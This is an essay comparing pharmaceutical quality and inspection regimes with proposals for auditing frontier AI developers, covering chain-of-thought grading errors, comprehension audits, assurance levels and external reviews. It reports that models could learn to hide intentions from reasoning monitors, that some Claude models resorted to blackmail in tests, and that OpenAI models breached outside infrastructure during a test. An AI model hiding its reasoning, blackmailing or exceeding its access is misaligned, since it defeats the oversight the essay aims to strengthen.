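Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed similar errors in the training of models they released. At Anthropic, reward code had access to the written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

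OpenAI found its error by building an automated detector and scanning past runs, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI tested whether the model's reasoning was still useful for monitoring and found little change. Redwood mostly agreed but argued that these tests could miss a narrow effect. For example, if the model mentioned a wish for power in one affected attempt in 1,000, and the grader marked down only those attempts, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while its overall score stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that the error had hidden something like this at perhaps 3%.

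*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a critique posted on the Alignment Forum, argues that checking just 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the error that affected 8% of samples. If the person checking knew what to look for, the chance of missing it would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier Anthropic error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so catching it with 95% confidence would take at least 30,000 checks. The critique also suggests an automated test that can run at scale, which changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes.

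One commenter doubted that the 8% error did any harm, since the reward for office or computing tasks should depend only on whether the model finished the job. Another replied that a grading model might well mark down a stated intention to cheat. An outsider can't tell which of them is right without the grader's instructions and scores.

### Where the comparison fails

A laboratory can check a tablet against a specification that sets the amount of active ingredient and the maximum amount of each known impurity. No such specification covers everything a general-purpose model should and should not do. A developer can specify parts of the process exactly, such as what the reward code may read, and set limits on the results of particular tests, but these requirements would still leave most of the model's behaviour unspecified.

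A large training run is also not one of hundreds of batches made from a settled recipe. OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant to check the effect of its grading error, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Experience with earlier models becomes less useful as models change. Anthropic gave its track record less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases.

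The causes of bad behaviour are a harder problem. Anthropic lists several kinds that would leave no visible trace in the data from the later stages of training. A model may pick up a habit from the text it is first trained on, which Anthropic believes is why some Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests. It may also draw a bad general lesson from examples that each look harmless. An auditor could therefore check every entry in the batch record and find nothing wrong. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) treats why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning as an open question, and offers a way to measure the pressures involved. Until such work matures, developers who fill in the "expected side effects" line on a change form will be partly guessing.

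Drug rules are lightest in early development, when AI may already need them. GLP exempts basic exploratory studies, and the detailed GMP regulations exempt most drugs in first-phase trials. ISPE notes that FDA still checks how companies make those trial drugs when it reviews their applications to begin testing in people. An unfinished drug can't leave the laboratory by itself, but OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure during an internal test. The natural time for a first release decision is therefore when staff give a model tools, network access or real work.

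One reply to these objections is that GMP was also incomplete at first. The word "current" in "current good manufacturing practice" lets the standard change as industry practice changes. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) points out that companies have moved from paper records to computerised systems and now to AI tools under regulations that date from the 1970s. Rules for training could likewise begin by requiring signed plans and complete logs, then add limits as researchers learn which settings matter.

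The blood-pressure drug valsartan shows how much such a system can miss in the meantime. In November 2011 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai approved a process change, including a different solvent, to raise yield and cut costs. The new process produced NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Routine testing didn't cover it, and the contaminated ingredient went into tablets for years. In June 2018 a customer complained of an unknown peak in a test for leftover solvents, and recalls followed in many countries. FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the recalled batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer among them.

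The company argued that predicting NDMA would have gone beyond current industry practice. FDA rejected this argument in its November 2018 warning letter, saying that common practice does not always meet GMP. FDA was probably right that the chemistry deserved a closer look, but the company had a change-control procedure and had used it. A form that asks what could go wrong can only identify risks that the person filling it in knows enough to foresee. That weakness would be worse in AI, where the equivalent of the chemistry is much less well understood. The change-control record was still useful because it showed when the process had changed.

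### Signing for work that AI wrote

All of these controls depend on people who understand what they approve. In April 2026 FDA cited a drug manufacturer, Purolea, for relying improperly on AI to meet its GMP duties, the first such case. The company had used AI agents to write specifications, procedures and master production records. It had also distributed drugs without process validation, and told FDA it did not know validation was required because the AI agent had not mentioned it.

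According to DLA Piper, FDA relied on two ordinary provisions of Part 211. One requires manufacturers to establish and follow written process controls, and the other requires the quality unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects the drug's quality. FDA does not forbid AI drafting, but an authorised person in that unit must review the result. Requiring that person's signature is easier than ensuring that they understand the document.

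Frontier developers face this problem on a much larger scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the output.

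Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor examine the people who develop AI systems. The auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and questions the team responsible at short notice, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers. For each important part, at least one of them must be able to explain the design, the code and the process. The grade is meant to reflect what they understood when they approved the work, not what they learned afterwards. A failure pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, and repeated failures can force the developer to roll back earlier releases.

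The formula used for the tablets also gives the number of audits needed. If a quarter of a developer's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to look for warning signs as well as sample at random.

The proposal's data come from open-source AI projects, where the amount of code has grown and human reviewers write fewer comments per line. This may mean that reviewers check the code less closely, but they may also comment less because the code is good. The audits would still be suited to finding errors like the ones at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, because an auditor could ask the owner of a training environment exactly what text the reward code reads. Under the proposal, the owner wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it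 does, beyond what the industry generally understands.

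## Who inspects, with what powers, and who would inspect AI developers

### Two layers of checking

Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits need an auditor from outside the company. Drug regulation uses both internal and external checks: testing laboratories have quality assurance units, drug plants have quality control units, and FDA inspectors visit both kinds of site. But FDA wrote in 2016 that competing priorities and limited resources restrict the number of inspections, so it looks to laboratory managers and the companies that pay for studies to help keep the data reliable.

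FDA's *Questions and Answers* (1981) describes four kinds of laboratory inspection. Routine inspections took place every two years, with advance notice, and covered one ongoing study and one finished one. Data audits checked submitted reports against their raw data. Directed inspections followed a tip or suspicious results, and follow-up inspections checked whether the laboratory had fixed earlier problems. Inspectors recorded and verified what they found, and left scientific judgements to FDA's reviewers at headquarters.

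Section 58.15 of the GLP rules lets inspectors examine the laboratory and copy the study records it must keep. If the laboratory refuses, FDA will not consider the study in support of an application. This threat is effective because the laboratory's client needs FDA's permission to sell the drug. The client may still have to submit the results under other rules, so it can't necessarily hide a bad result by keeping inspectors out.

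### The findings inspectors do not read

The same section exempts from inspection the quality assurance unit's findings and any action the laboratory recommended or took in response. An inspector can see which study the unit inspected, when, and who did it, but not what that person found. FDA (2007) explains in a policy guide that it wants companies' internal audits to be "candid and meaningful", and staff may write less down if they expect a regulator to read their notes.

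Under this policy, an inspector may spend days looking for a problem the laboratory already knows about, or miss it altogether. Inspectors also can't easily tell whether a quality unit finds little because the work is good or because it isn't looking. FDA can ask managers to certify that the audits took place and that staff made any necessary corrections. It can also obtain the findings in litigation or with a warrant. Companies must report departures from GLP with each submission, according to FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings Post Conference Report* (1979). Inspectors may also read investigations of product failures and manufacturing errors, which the policy doesn't cover.

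FDA has dropped a similar exemption for medical devices. Since 2 February 2026, its inspectors have been able to read device makers' internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*. Some companies had warned that this would make the reports less complete or useful. FDA replied that other countries' regulators could already see them, according to *FDA inspections* (LeBlanc, 2024), which shared the reply on a forum for regulatory professionals. If device makers' internal audits become noticeably blander over the next few years, that will be evidence for keeping the exemption in GLP.

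An AI developer's internal reviewers would face the same pressure. One option, inferred from the drug rules, is to keep their working notes private but give the outside auditor access to the transcripts, training logs and incident investigations.

### From written observations to disqualification

At the end of a visit, the inspector gives the laboratory a list of objectionable practices on a form called the FDA-483, and managers can dispute them or promise corrections. In 1981 FDA followed up with a letter that required an answer within 30 days for less serious breaches and within 10 days for significant ones. FDA can also reject a single study or go to court.

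The heaviest sanction in the GLP rules is disqualifying the whole laboratory. FDA can do this only if it finds that the laboratory broke the rules, that this damaged the validity of its studies, and that lesser measures have failed or would probably fail. It may then presume that the laboratory's earlier studies are also unacceptable, and the companies that relied on them must prove otherwise. A drug already on the market can lose its approval if FDA rejects a study that supported it. The laboratory can apply for reinstatement once it shows that it has corrected the problems.

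### How well inspections work

According to FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984), 72% of inspection reports since 1976 showed few or no substantial departures from GLP. Another 23% showed minor to significant departures that the laboratory could correct voluntarily, and 4% showed major ones that it had to correct by a deadline. FDA had evaluated 710 reports by the end of its 1982 fiscal year, so 4% would be about 28. The agency concluded that the scandals before 1976 had been exceptions and proposed lighter rules. Among other changes, the final version, FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987), cut paperwork and no longer required quality assurance staff to inspect every phase of a study, only to inspect often enough to ensure its integrity.

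Those figures show what inspectors wrote down, mostly at laboratories that knew they were coming. They can't show how many problems the inspectors missed.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested inspections against later recalls, which inspectors don't control. It compared 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants with 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants, using data that Cutting Tool Engineering dates to 2000–2006. A bad inspection predicted recalls, but the link became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third, whatever the inspection had found.

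Siemsen suggested that familiarity lets a plant relax its standards. The study was observational, though, and FDA might have sent the same investigators back to the plants it worried about most. The researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year for $800,000 in extra travel (INFORMS, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017). At $8,000 per recall prevented, rotation would be worth trying even if the true effect is much smaller.

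Advance notice is another weakness, because a plant with weeks to prepare can tidy its records. FDA used to give many foreign drug plants weeks of warning, and in 2014 it began a pilot in India with short-notice and unannounced visits. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections with the most serious outcome rose by almost 60%. Some of the rise may reflect which plants FDA visited, since it didn't assign plants to surprise visits at random. FDA ended the pilot in 2015.

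Inspectors had help from an insider at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. Dinesh Thakur, a manager, had gathered evidence that the company was inventing test data. He resigned in 2005 and wrote to FDA. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. The US Department of Justice said that Ranbaxy had given FDA false dates for stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps. Staff had run some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, instead of at the required intervals. The records of such tests can look complete, but someone who knows how staff produced them can tell an inspector where to look. Even with his help, the guilty plea came nearly eight years after Thakur first contacted FDA.

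### The 2016 attempt to strengthen GLP

In 2016, FDA proposed shifting more of the oversight to laboratories' own managers. Senior managers would have been responsible for a complete quality system, including regular reviews of whether the quality assurance unit was effective. The unit would have had to review each protocol before the study began. The regulation would also have stated that FDA could read the unit's findings when necessary to ensure compliance. FDA estimated that the changes would cost $51.9 million a year but could not quantify the benefits.

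The proposal had drawn 78 commenters when the comment period closed in January 2017 (FDA, 2017). *Pharma Companies Take Issue With FDA Proposal to Overhaul Nonclinical Study Regulations* (Brennan, 2017) reported criticism from a group of more than 170 drug companies, including Pfizer and Novartis. Eight years after the proposal, FDA still had not issued a final rule. AI legislators who plan to start with light rules and tighten them later should expect similar delays.

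### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors do most of the outside checking. They would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and would examine the whole company as well as its models. The paper's main comparisons are with financial accounts, consumer products, food supply chains, cars and aircraft rather than with medicines, so the parallels with GMP and GLP drawn here are inferences.

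Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an audit's readers still have to take on trust:

| Level | What the audit can offer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mainly of one system, that relies heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risk across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
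| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a fuller check of systems, organisation and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would get more access at higher audit levels. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors may need access to information that includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise data that the company can't share directly. Auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions change. A new model release or a serious incident would trigger another review.

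By this measure, GLP inspections fall well short of AAL-4. Ranbaxy and IBT both deceived FDA for years, and the agency's inspectors visit occasionally rather than monitoring continuously. A regime can evidently be useful without ruling out deception, as long as the people who rely on its results know that deception is possible.

### An auditor on the inside

A developer could also build the inner layer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) takes its design from corporate internal audit, where auditors report directly to the board. An AI internal auditor would therefore have a more independent reporting line than GLP's quality assurance unit, which reports to the laboratory's management and the study director.

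The first design choice is what to audit. Gomez and colleagues compare three areas:

| Area | Example | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do dangerous-capability tests reflect real behaviour? | Fast | High |
| Surrounding systems | Do access controls and monitoring work in practice? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Can the safety committee stop a release? | Slowest | Low |

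Model audits examine the source of the risk most directly, but they need scarce specialists and don't prevent theft of the weights. Combining all three areas is the most expensive option and gives the most durable coverage.

The second choice is who conducts the audit. In-house staff can see sensitive material with less risk of leaks, while outsiders are more credible. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The third choice is how often to audit. They cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so a purely annual audit could miss three of them. They suggest different schedules for different subjects, since a board's powers change less often than a model does.

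The last choice is how much auditors can see, which ranges from policies and organisation charts to incident records, code and live logs. More technical access improves the audit but makes a leak more damaging. A company can limit the risk with secure rooms, time limits and different permissions for different auditors.

### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

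In Europe, companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking whether their management of systemic risk is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the commitment lets each company decide how to organise the checking and who should do it.

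The closest American proposal to an FDA inspectorate is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. These evaluators would see far more than an inspector who comes every two years, but they would also get to know the company's staff far better than the device investigators in Ball, Siemsen and Shah's data knew the staff at the sites they inspected, so it would be sensible to rotate them between companies.

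An audit also depends on the standard the company is compared with. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, make large developers publish their own safety frameworks. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, but a company with a vague framework will pass more easily than one that made precise promises. Drug manufacturers also write their own procedures, but GMP sets out which procedures every manufacturer must have, and FDA can find a manufacturer's procedures inadequate, as it did in the valsartan case.

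Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies against their own policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. They accept that this requires meaningful standards that companies have strong reasons to follow. Until such standards exist, auditors should state plainly whether they checked that the company kept its promises or that its controls are good enough, because the first is a much weaker finding.

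### What METR could and could not settle

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows what outside access can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (harmful goals or behaviour that the company did not intend). METR's best guess was that this was right. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and that reason will weaken as the models improve.

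METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the published report could not have known this. Checking the public version against the omitted examples is the AI equivalent of comparing a final study report with the raw data.

METR still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. More records might reduce that uncertainty but could not remove it as long as nobody has a reliable test for misalignment. METR also has no legal power to demand records, and a developer that turns it away faces no automatic consequence comparable to FDA's refusal to consider a study.

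### Power over sales and power over tests

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that FDA's ability to inspect tests depends heavily on its power to keep a drug off the market. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a company must run tests before it can take some further step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. FDA checks how companies run their tests because it needs the results to make that decision. Companies cooperate partly because they will need approval for their next drug. New drugs earn more than old ones, so even a profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

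No US statute makes the release of an AI model depend on such an approval. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require one for advanced models, but Congress has not passed it. If regulators cannot block a release, an audit law needs another penalty for refusing access, such as a fine large enough to matter to a frontier developer. Carpenter and Ezell note that governments can require tests and audits without an approval system.

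Carpenter and Ezell also describe the conditions that make drug approval workable, and frontier AI meets some better than others. The companies are easy to identify, since only a few can afford the largest training runs. The product is harder to define. A drug is a particular molecule, while a model's abilities change with its tools, safeguards and later training, and other companies may build on it. Drug regulators also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Carpenter and Ezell see deep uncertainty about which harms to expect from AI.

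GLP-style rules could help most with observing the tests. A company must register a drug with FDA before testing it in people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials. But an AI developer can test a model in private, so it would have to file each master schedule entry with a regulator before the test began.

Carpenter and Ezell's definition doesn't limit the veto to sales, so a regulator could also veto internal use or the next large training run. To do so, it would need to see what happens inside the company before release.

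### Expertise, independence and box-ticking

There may be too few qualified auditors. Most people who understand frontier training work for the developers, and governments struggle to match their pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations pool specialists and automate routine checks. Dividing the work as GLP does could also help. Auditors with ordinary training can check whether a protocol predates a test or whether a log has gaps, and leave the science to a smaller group of experts. Gomez and colleagues similarly find that conventional security and governance auditors can do much of the work outside the model. But dividing the work won't produce more people who can judge whether a misalignment test is any good.

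Auditors who depend on a developer for fees or access, much as IBT depended on Monsanto, may be lenient with it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies can't seek out a lenient one, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce this dependence. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and charging the developer, though it would then have to guard against its own closeness to the industry.

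Companies can also produce paperwork that satisfies the auditor while the risky work goes on as before. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own tests and change the scope when they find something odd. The drug cases suggest adding surprise visits, rotating auditors and giving employees a safe way to report what the records leave out. At Ranbaxy, Thakur could tell FDA which records to distrust because he had helped investigate them from the inside. California's SB 53 already protects whistleblowers.
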